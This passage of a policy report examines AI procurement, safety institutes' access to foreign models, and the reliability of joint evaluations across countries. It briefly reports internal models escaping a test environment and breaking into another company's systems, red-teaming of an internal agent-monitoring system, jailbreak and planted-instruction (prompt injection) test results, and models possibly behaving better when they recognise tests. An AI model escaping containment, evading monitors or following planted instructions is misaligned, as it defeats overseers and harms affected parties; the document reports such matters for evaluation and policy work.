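| Average cost per private coding task | $1.41 | $1.58 |

Ergo does best on the tests that Amazon wrote from its own business. Amazon calls these the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. That is a fair argument, but a model developed at Amazon may still suit Amazon's kind of work. A company that cares only about results would often choose Kimi based on the public tests.

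The launch shows that Amazon expects some demand for American open models, but the spending and usage data described here can't confirm that demand because they all predate Ergo. If American companies switch from Kimi to Ergo over the next year, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because Ergo is American, since it was also about 10% cheaper and took a third less time per task in Amazon's comparison. Better evidence that nationality matters would be a company moving to Ergo for work that Kimi did better, or a difference in switching between federal contractors, who have to consider the GSA clause, and similar companies that never sell to the government.

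Buying American models also does not remove dependence on the supplier. DeepSeek released its model under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone do almost anything with it. Under Ergo's licence, a company that offers the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in a 12-month period. A large European cloud company could therefore host DeepSeek's model without permission but would need Amazon's consent to host Ergo.

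### How far the division goes

There is good evidence that China and a few countries where American services are restricted use different models from most of the West. The evidence is strong for consumer chatbots, though the figures are a year old, but weak for American companies' software, where Chinese models account for little of the spending but a substantial and fast-growing share of the work.

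The evidence that the market is dividing into many national ones is much weaker. Hosting is probably dividing fastest, because governments ask for local versions of American cloud services and the companies now sell them. However, the available figures count projects and products rather than the work that runs on them. Some governments, including France's, have also begun to choose domestic suppliers for particular uses. A national split is hard to find in the underlying models, since most countries still use models from the United States and China. The main exceptions are the models from Mistral and Cohere.

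The most useful number for the Network's countries would be the overlap in model use between pairs of members, such as France and Canada, but nobody publishes the data needed to calculate it. Microsoft's map covers only one developer, Menlo surveyed only Americans, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical users in any country. Governments could at least measure their own use. Canada already has a public register, which would need one more column for the name and version of the model each system uses.

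## Who may test a model from another country

Even if every ministry bought only domestic AI, safety institutes would still need to test foreign models, because companies, private citizens and criminals in their countries would keep using them. How much an institute can find out depends on what the developer gives it and what the developer's government allows.

### Five grades of access

The lowest grade of access is the public interface, the website or API that ordinary customers use. A tester can see how the product answers and whether it refuses dangerous requests, but refusals are weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed, because a safeguard that fails 1% of the time would still block all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that failure rate, an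 attacker who sends 10,000 prompts would get through about 100 times.

The public interface can also hide which model is answering. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Fable launched in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An outsider who asked Fable about hacking might therefore have measured the weaker model.

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. The developer can then fix problems before anyone can exploit them. However, the tester may have only a few days, and the developer can keep changing the model afterwards, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

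To test for the most dangerous abilities, institutes want a version of the model with its safeguards off. On a test of 200 questions about making pathogens, for example, the ordinary version might refuse 180 and answer 16 of the other 20 correctly. It would score 8%, but it might know the answers to most of the questions it refused. Testing the version without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by defeating them. The tester also needs the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

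None of this shows how a developer trains its models, guards them against theft or supervises the AI agents that its own staff use. To learn that, a tester needs internal documents and preferably interviews with employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026 one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

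Relying on internal documents also means trusting the company to be honest. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

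A tester who has a model's trained parameters, or weights, can run it without the developer seeing the prompts, which matters to an institute whose test questions are secret. The tester can also study the model's internal workings and train it further to remove its refusals. But the weights do not show how the company behaves, and they do not include the filters that a developer may run around the model on its own service.

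### Where the permission comes from

An institute can obtain access on several grounds, and most of them favour the government of the country where the developer is based.

| Ground | Who can use it | What it usually gives |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Any tester the developer accepts | Anything up to versions without safeguards, and occasionally internal documents |
| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model, through its interface or other technical means |
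| US framework of June 2026 | The US government | Pre-deployment access |
| Contract terms | The buyer | The product as the buyer uses it |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | The parameters |

Voluntary agreements give the deepest access in practice. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of the US government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which foreign colleagues normally cannot enter.

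The terms can easily change. According to the same page, the three new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the government's AI Action Plan. An institute abroad has even less influence over such terms, but it can sign its own agreements. Microsoft has a parallel agreement with UK AISI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

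The EU is the exception because it can compel a foreign developer to let it test a model. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, if the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

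Under the Act's timetable, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers, so it does not depend on public procurement. If every European ministry switched to Mistral, OpenAI would still be selling to millions of other customers in the EU, and the Commission could still demand access. A developer could avoid this only by keeping the model out of the EU. The power's main weakness is that it is hard to use on a model that the developer has not yet released, or has released only elsewhere.

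The EU's code of practice for these models partly fills the gap. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies that sign it must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Developers can do this by hiring a private firm, so the code does not guarantee any government a role in the evaluation. An Illinois law, SB 315, similarly requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

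The American framework is voluntary and serves one government. An executive order of June 2026 called for giving the US government access to the leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system because the government used other powers that month to keep models off the market, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

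In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Allied governments therefore have no public account of how it works or whether American officials may share what they learn. If developers get used to showing each model to Washington first, foreign institutes could also get access later or have less time to test. A voluntary agreement with a developer would not prevent this.

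### Testing rights in the GSA clause

A buyer can write testing rights into its contract, and GSA's AI clause is the most developed example. The March 2026 draft allowed the government to test a supplier's system at any time with its own benchmarks, and required the supplier to provide tools for running them automatically. The tests had to cover the production system as configured for government users. This is useful because a supplier's instructions, filters and document searches can make a product behave quite differently from the underlying model.

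GSA treated its benchmarks, test data and methods as government property and accepted "no obligation to disclose" them. It was allowed, but not required, to share the results with a supplier to help the supplier fix problems. Secrecy has a good justification, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without otherwise improving it. But secrecy also means nobody outside the government can check whether the questions are sound.

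The June draft required slightly more disclosure. According to Jenner & Block, the government still would not have to reveal its benchmarks or methods in advance, but it would have to reveal them if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor. A supplier accused of selling an unsafe model would apparently not have had the same protection.

The final clause keeps the government's right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" (quoted in Will). According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), suppliers must now make their best efforts to provide the testing tools, a softer duty than in March. Neither summary mentions a duty to disclose the benchmarks, so the government can probably still keep them secret, at least until it acts on the results. It can also suspend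 a model at any time, so a supplier could lose business over a test it has never seen.

The item on ideological content has little to do with safety as the institutes understand it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she did not know exactly what the phrase means. She worried that officials could use it to reject a company whose output they dislike. A foreign institute would have trouble using a single score that combined the government's findings on safety and ideology, but separate scores would avoid this problem.

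The clause also requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts, before retiring a model, to give the government access to both the old and the new version for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. If another company controls the model, the supplier has five business days to pass on that company's notice of retirement and must try to provide the new version as soon as it becomes available. Zava warns private buyers that such an overlap is of little use unless they have their own tests ready to run. The overlap also differs from pre-deployment access, because the new version may already be on sale to everyone else.

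For AI agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which sources it searched and which model handled the request. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An investigator could use it to reconstruct what an agent did, but it would be poor evidence of why the agent did it.

These rights give the government less access than CAISI gets from developers. The government tests a product with its safeguards on, and the clause's rights to documents mostly cover material that the supplier already has. But the clause is enforceable, whereas a developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

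Only buyers get such rights. A British or Japanese ministry could negotiate similar ones with an American supplier, though a small government has less bargaining power than GSA. A ministry that buys only from domestic suppliers has no contract with foreign developers, so it has no such rights over their products. This is the most direct way a domestic preference could reduce testing across borders. The loss would be modest for a safety institute, which can learn much of the same through an ordinary customer account. It would mainly lose the summaries of agents' actions, the notice of changes and the chance to test the system exactly as officials use it.

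### How CAISI helps GSA choose

On 18 March 2026, less than two weeks after GSA published its first draft, CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA on testing AI for federal offices. The work supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try chat assistants, coding tools and other AI products before adopting them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for measuring performance, security and functionality in the work that officials do. The partners also plan guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

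MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. CAISI also examines unreleased models for national security dangers, so the same centre will help decide how agencies compare products. GSA said the partnership is meant to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

The arrangement could help agencies make better-informed purchases, because few could build a good test themselves. But "pre-deployment" has a narrower meaning here than in CAISI's agreements with developers, because an agency can assess a product before deploying it in its own offices even if the developer released the model years earlier. A product that summarises documents accurately and protects its users' data might still help someone design a cyberattack, so a good result on USAi would not show that a model is safe to release.

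The memorandum does not mention foreign institutes. If CAISI used GSA's secret benchmarks, the results might be of little use to colleagues abroad, who could not repeat the test or see what was in it.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISI did not need permission for its best-known tests of foreign models. It downloaded the parameters of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran them on its own servers. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published at the end of September 2025, compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones in almost every test, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity.

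The safety results were worse. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American comparison models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. Because CAISI ran the downloaded parameters, its figures don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service. They best indicate the risk to companies that host the model themselves, as many American firms using Chinese AI do.

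CAISI later tested other Chinese models. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models. The model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In 2026 the centre also assessed GLM-5.2.

CAISI could test the models from DeepSeek and the other developers because the developers had published them. It ran the tests as instructed in the White House's AI Action Plan, and its access did not depend on any American purchase. If anything, the testing influenced buying. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but an official who wants to sell American AI abroad has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and buyers in other countries would give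 more weight to a second institute's results.

This access will last only as long as Chinese companies publish the parameters of their best models. Anyone who has a copy of published parameters can keep it, but the developers can keep the next model closed. CAISI would then have to test that model through the public interface, on servers where a Chinese company could read its questions. Testing American models from China is already much harder, because the leading ones are closed and mostly unavailable there.

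### British tests of American models

UK AISI has had unusually deep access to closed models from another country. It and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 it examined the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the company gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and let them see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could test the others one at a time.

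The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The company fixed some with engineering changes and others by adjusting its filters. A tester using the public interface might have found some of the same flaws, but would have had to defeat every layer of protection at once. After a failed attempt, the tester would not have known which layer had blocked it.

The developers chose to give this access, and they do not seem to have done so in return for government purchases. The first tests took place before Britain signed its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers also had other reasons to cooperate, since UK AISI has skilled staff and a large budget, and its free testing helps them find flaws before attackers do. Buying and testing may be harder to separate in future because the OpenAI memorandum covers both.

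That explanation suggests that a smaller institute would have trouble getting the same treatment, even in a country that buys a lot of American AI. Each additional tester takes up the developer's staff time and adds to the risk of a leak, so a company can reasonably decide that two government institutes are enough.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners it named at launch were mostly large American companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and included no EU body. Their task was to secure their own software, which is different from evaluating the model's dangers.

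UK AISI was able to evaluate Mythos Preview, and reported that month that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. But the British government learned from the evaluation within days what the model could do, even though almost nobody in Britain could use it.

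The European Commission had a weaker position. It could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview in April, but it needed the company's consent because its power to demand access did not begin until August. Even then, it would have had to argue that Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market, which is debatable because the company supplied it only to chosen partners.

Anthropic made these decisions, and its stated reason was security. A government could not have joined the programme by buying more Claude subscriptions, and it is not clear that buying fewer would have excluded it. The British institute's advantage came from an existing relationship with the company and a record of finding serious flaws. The EU had put its effort into a legal power that took effect a few months too late.

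### The export-control action of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, alongside Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

Lawfare describes a withdrawal, while Modern Ghana's report on France's reaction describes a cut-off of non-American users. The two accounts may be compatible. American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if that person is in California. An online service that can't check its customers' citizenship may have to shut out everyone to exclude foreigners.

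During those 19 days, an institute in London or Tokyo that reached the models through Anthropic's servers was a foreign user, and would have lost access unless the order or a separate licence made an exception for allied governments. Any British loss of access was short, since UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July with the model's cyber safeguards off. That exercise led to a serious incident.

Here the US government decided on access, and neither the developer nor the foreign institute could overrule it. Procurement played no visible part, since the order concerned only who could use the models. The order affected loyal customers of American AI as much as countries that wanted to replace it.

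The episode exposed a risk to institutes that a good relationship with a developer does not remove. UK AISI's agreements bind at most the company, which has to obey the US government. Article 92 would not have solved the problem either. The Commission could have threatened Anthropic with a fine, but the company would then have had to break either European law or American export law, and the penalties for breaking export law can include prison. An institute could protect itself better if the developer placed a copy of the model in a secure facility in the institute's country before any order arrived. However, moving the parameters there would probably need American approval, and developers have strong reasons to keep every copy of their most valuable models under their control.

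## When one institute can rely on another's results

An institute that has lost or never had access to a foreign model can still learn about it from an institute that tested it. Relying on others' results would also save work, because ten institutes that each tested every important model would mostly repeat one another. But a score depends on many choices that readers can't see from the score alone, and the Network's members have only begun to standardize those choices.

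### From shared methods to mutual recognition

The least demanding way for institutes to rely on one another is to share methods, so that they plan, run and report tests in similar ways. They have to agree on technical matters, but they don't have to trust one another's work. In joint testing, several institutes divide up the work of testing one model. They need a model they can all use, common test questions, and staff who have the time.

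An institute accepts a result as evidence when it acts on another institute's finding without repeating the test. Suppose the Canadian institute reads a British finding that a new model can break into a common type of banking system, and warns Canadian banks the next day. The Canadian institute isn't obliged to act on the finding, but to do so responsibly it has to know which version of the model the British tested, whether the safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried. Ideally it would also see the logs, the full record of what the model received and produced.

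Mutual recognition removes most of that freedom, because each party agrees in advance to accept the other's results or certificates. The parties need a common standard for passing, a way to check that every tester is competent, and a rule that gives the result some practical effect.

| Step | What it requires | Whether the institutes have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Agreement on how to run and report tests | Partly, through guidance completed in July 2026 |
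| Joint testing | A model, questions and staff in common | Yes, in three published exercises |
| Acceptance as evidence | Enough detail to judge a test without repeating it | Perhaps informally, but under no published arrangement |
| Mutual recognition | A pass mark, checks on testers and a practical effect | No |

The British and American institutes came close to accepting each other's results in late 2024, when they jointly tested two models before release. But both did some of the testing, so neither had to rely entirely on the other. Each institute assessed GLM-5.2 when it appeared in June 2026. Some informal acceptance probably happens, since governments surely read allied institutes' reports and UK AISI counts allied governments among its audience. But no institute seems to have published a rule on when another's result can replace its own test.

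*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If British testers get a model to complete an attack, a colleague in Ottawa can read the logs and confirm that it worked, but if they report that the model failed, the colleague still has to ask whether better prompts or more attempts would have changed the outcome. Institutes could therefore start by accepting one another's warnings and keep testing for themselves before they treat a model as safe.

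### Three institutes test one model

The Network's joint exercises give the best evidence of how much results depend on who runs the test. Members ran them mainly to improve their methods, and most of the models tested were already out of date or far from the most capable.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed open and closed models |
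| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards and hacking | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |
| American role | Joint leader | Advice on the hacking results | None recorded |

For the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Meta's open-weight model Llama. They used ordinary academic tests, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. That mattered little because the members wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same answer.

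At first, the three teams' results did not match. On a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the text's length. After the corrections, Singapore's figure for the same model rose to 96.2%, which reduced the measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

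The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time there was no error to correct. The teams scored the answers for both accuracy and completeness:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples | 82.7 |

The American team had spent more time improving its instructions. Britain reported a score of 73.3 ± 0.4, but that margin covers only chance variation within one set-up. A reader could easily conclude that the model's ability was known to within a point, when better instructions would have added more than nine points.

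The figure another institute should accept depends on what it wants to know. The American figure better indicates what a determined user could get from the model, while one of the lower figures may be closer to what a casual user gets.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise involved many more members. Singapore and Japan led tests of safeguards in ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and Britain led tests of hacking ability. The models tested were open-weight models from Mistral and Google.

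Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and copyright. Singapore ran them all on two models, and native speakers judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the native speakers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Both models, however, handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

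A third language model also graded every answer. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the model graded the answer as acceptable because of the warning. An institute without Japanese speakers would have had no easy way to notice. This is a good reason to rely on colleagues abroad, since the Japanese institute can judge Japanese answers better than institutes in London or Ottawa can.

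Results are harder to share when the right answer depends on local law. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt that tested for copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a user copy it there was harmless, but it remains protected in Britain until the end of 2035. The Canadian institute could therefore correctly accept an answer that the British institute would correctly reject.

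Outsiders could not use the results to judge either product, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but report their scores under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". They also describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, whereas Mistral Large 2, the version with open weights, had 123 billion, so it is unclear which model Singapore tested. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is safe to release.

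The British team ran Mistral Large more than 130,000 times on hacking tests, including one that the French institute had written for its own use. Having learned from the November pilot, the members agreed on their prompts before they started, which saved time reconciling the results afterwards.

### Agents and unreliable graders

In July 2025 the Network published tests of agents, which are harder to evaluate because they take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools, such as an email program that sent no real emails. In one type of task, an agent had to read a file for a user that contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passed if it completed the task and ignored the instruction.

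*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. These figures are much lower than in February, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent can fail a test by not completing the task, without doing anything dangerous. The agents failed to complete harmless tasks in English about 30% of the time, sometimes because of faults in the tools or translations.

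The sample was also small. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language. At a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so most differences between languages could be due to chance.

Automated grading worked less well for agents than it had for ordinary conversation. Two language models graded the agents. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. At those error rates, an institute needs to know who or what graded the tasks before it relies on another institute's pass rate.

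Several members also changed the set-up on purpose. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the safety of one agent. But in the hacking tests, a higher temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other, so a setting that makes no difference to one model may still affect another. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the amount of text that the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

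Members also contributed very different kinds of work. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared each member's role in all three exercises and found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them. The reports may leave out some of their work, and Canada, a rich country, may have preferred other tasks. Still, a member that never runs the tests will depend most on other institutes' results and have the least practice in spotting errors in them. The automated graders did worst in Telugu and Hindi, which are spoken in India, a country outside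 the Network, and in Kiswahili, which is spoken in Kenya, a member that had no control over the grading.

### Whether the United States withdrew

Rost writes that the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that the Network's coordinating role is increasingly nominal as a result. The published record supports a narrower claim. Rost's only cited source for the withdrawal is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the British institute's change of name.

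The US institute took a small part in the February 2025 exercise, three months after it had been one of the three leaders. The Network's own summary credits American "input and analysis" on the hacking tests, although the lists of participants in Vij and colleagues' report and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) both omit the United States.

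By July, the United States was no longer a participant. Neither UK AISI nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists it as one, and Adan and colleagues found no American role. The American institute had changed its name and mission the month before.

The United States stayed in the Network, however. CAISI hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and contributed ideas from its draft guidance on automated tests. The Network's guidance of July 2026 lists the United States as a member, repeatedly cites that American draft, and recommends a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing logs.

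The United States had therefore stopped taking part in joint tests by July 2025 but kept working with the other members on methods. There is no sign that it formally renounced a commitment. Its absence since then is also hard to interpret, because the Network had published no further exercise by October 2026, when Adan and colleagues last checked. If the members run another and the United States stays away, Rost's description will be easier to defend.

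### What the July 2026 guidance settles

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree on several practices that would make a result easier for others to judge. The Network's first guidance document is for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms, and does not bind the members.

Evaluators should score every model with the same criteria and the same grader, and check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. They should keep complete logs and record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the version of the testing code, all settings and whether safeguards were on. The host matters even for an open-weight model, because some companies run compressed copies that perform worse. To detect such copies, the Network advises evaluators to compare early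 results with others' published figures, a limited form of reliance on other testers' work.

The members also agreed on how to keep evaluators from unintentionally inflating scores. A tester who repeatedly improves the prompts using a set of questions, then reports the score on those same questions, will make the model look better than it is. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for early experiments and 146 for improving the prompts. The reported score would come only from the remaining 50, which nobody had looked at while tuning.

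These practices would probably have exposed the mathematics problem of November 2024 sooner, since the teams would have agreed on how to extract and score the answers. They would not have removed the gap in the reading scores. The Network allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, and it lets the evaluator decide how much effort is appropriate. Britain and the United States could therefore both follow the guidance today and still report reading scores of 73 and 83.

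The document also leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous models, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, and tests of how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The British work on OpenAI's safeguards and the simulated attack on a corporate network fall outside its scope. The AI Security Institute says members plan to cover agents next.

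The interpretation of results is also out of scope, which may be the largest gap for institutes that want to rely on one another. Two institutes could follow every recommendation, both find that a model answers 60% of difficult virology questions correctly, and still disagree about whether that is alarming.

The members list as open questions whether a cheaper, smaller version of a test counts as good practice and which steps a tester with little money should prioritise. The French institute has suggested first identifying which decision the result will inform, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. No one has a reliable way to measure how often a model recognises a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, ten institutes could all reach the same wrong result.

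### What sharing the work would save

Suppose 12 important models come out in a year and all ten member institutes want to know how dangerous each one is. If every institute tests every model, they carry out 120 evaluations. They could instead choose a lead tester for each model and have the other nine each repeat a tenth of the work. Each model would then take the effort of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 evaluations, and all 12 would take 22.8. Having only the institute in the developer's country test each model would take the least work.

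| Arrangement | Calculation | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Every institute tests every model | 12 × 10 | 120 |
| A lead test and nine partial repeats | 12 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) | 22.8 |
| Only the home institute tests | 12 × 1 | 12 |

The saving from partial repeats would be smaller, because some of the work does not shrink with the test. Each institute has to obtain access, install the software and learn how the model behaves. If this takes up 30% of the work of a full evaluation, doing it and repeating a tenth of the rest takes 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37 of a full evaluation. The total then rises to the equivalent of about 52 full evaluations, still less than half of 120.

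The chance of catching the lead tester's mistakes also depends on how the nine institutes choose their tenths. Suppose the lead tester has missed a serious problem that shows up in only one of 200 tasks. If each institute picks its tasks at random, the chance that at least one of them picks that task is about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). If they divide the tasks without overlap, they cover 90% of the test without running any more tasks. But with random choice, several institutes will sometimes check the same task and can catch one another's mistakes.

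For a closed model, the developer would have to give access to ten institutes, and some developers will refuse. When one does, the checkers could study the lead tester's logs instead. They could have found Singapore's problem with the mathematics answers this way, because logs can show that the software misread an answer or that a length limit cut it off. They would have had more trouble with the reading test, because logs don't show how a model would have responded to better prompts.

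Testing only at home takes 10.8 fewer evaluations than the arrangement with partial repeats, but nobody would check the results. In November 2024, Singapore found its error because two other teams had run the same test. The total of 12 also assumes that every developer comes from a member country. Chinese models have no home institute in the Network, so no member would test them if institutes tested only at home. CAISI would have to test most of the leading closed models on a small budget, and it also has the job of promoting American AI.

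### How other fields recognise foreign tests

Governments already accept foreign test results for many products. The closest precedent is probably the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker states what the product should protect against, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than 30 countries, including every country in the Network except Kenya, recognise one another's certificates. Some, such as Britain since 2019, accept certificates but don't issue them.

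The participants inspect one another's certification bodies from time to time, and each certificate applies to a particular version of a product. In 2014 they limited recognition mainly to basic levels of testing and to products tested against requirements they had written together. A country may refuse a certificate if its own laws require it to, for example to protect classified information. The arrangement is not legally binding, which suggests that AI institutes could make substantial progress towards mutual recognition without a treaty.

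Under the EU's mutual recognition agreements with countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia, by contrast, each side keeps its own rules but lets approved bodies in the other's territory check products against them. An American laboratory can certify that a radio meets European requirements before the manufacturer ships it. For AI, the British institute would test a model by Japanese criteria and Japan would accept the result. This would solve the problem of *The Waste Land*, provided that the British institute had enough people who understood the Japanese criteria.

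Such agreements can take a long time to work. The EU and the United States signed theirs in 1998, and the part on medical devices never came fully into operation. They had to renegotiate the part on inspections of medicine factories, and American officials then assessed each EU country's inspectorate. The assessments finished in July 2019, 21 years after the signing. The inspectors are public officials who examine a company's practices, so they resemble AI institutes more closely than commercial laboratories do.

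Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body from outside the EU can do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the Act's requirements, which cover independence, competence and confidentiality, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. But the article concerns bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and biometric products. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models separately, so Article 39 would not let a British evaluation of GPT-6 replace a European one. The AI Office could still treat the British report as evidence.

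| Condition | Common Criteria | EU recognition agreements | Article 39 | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
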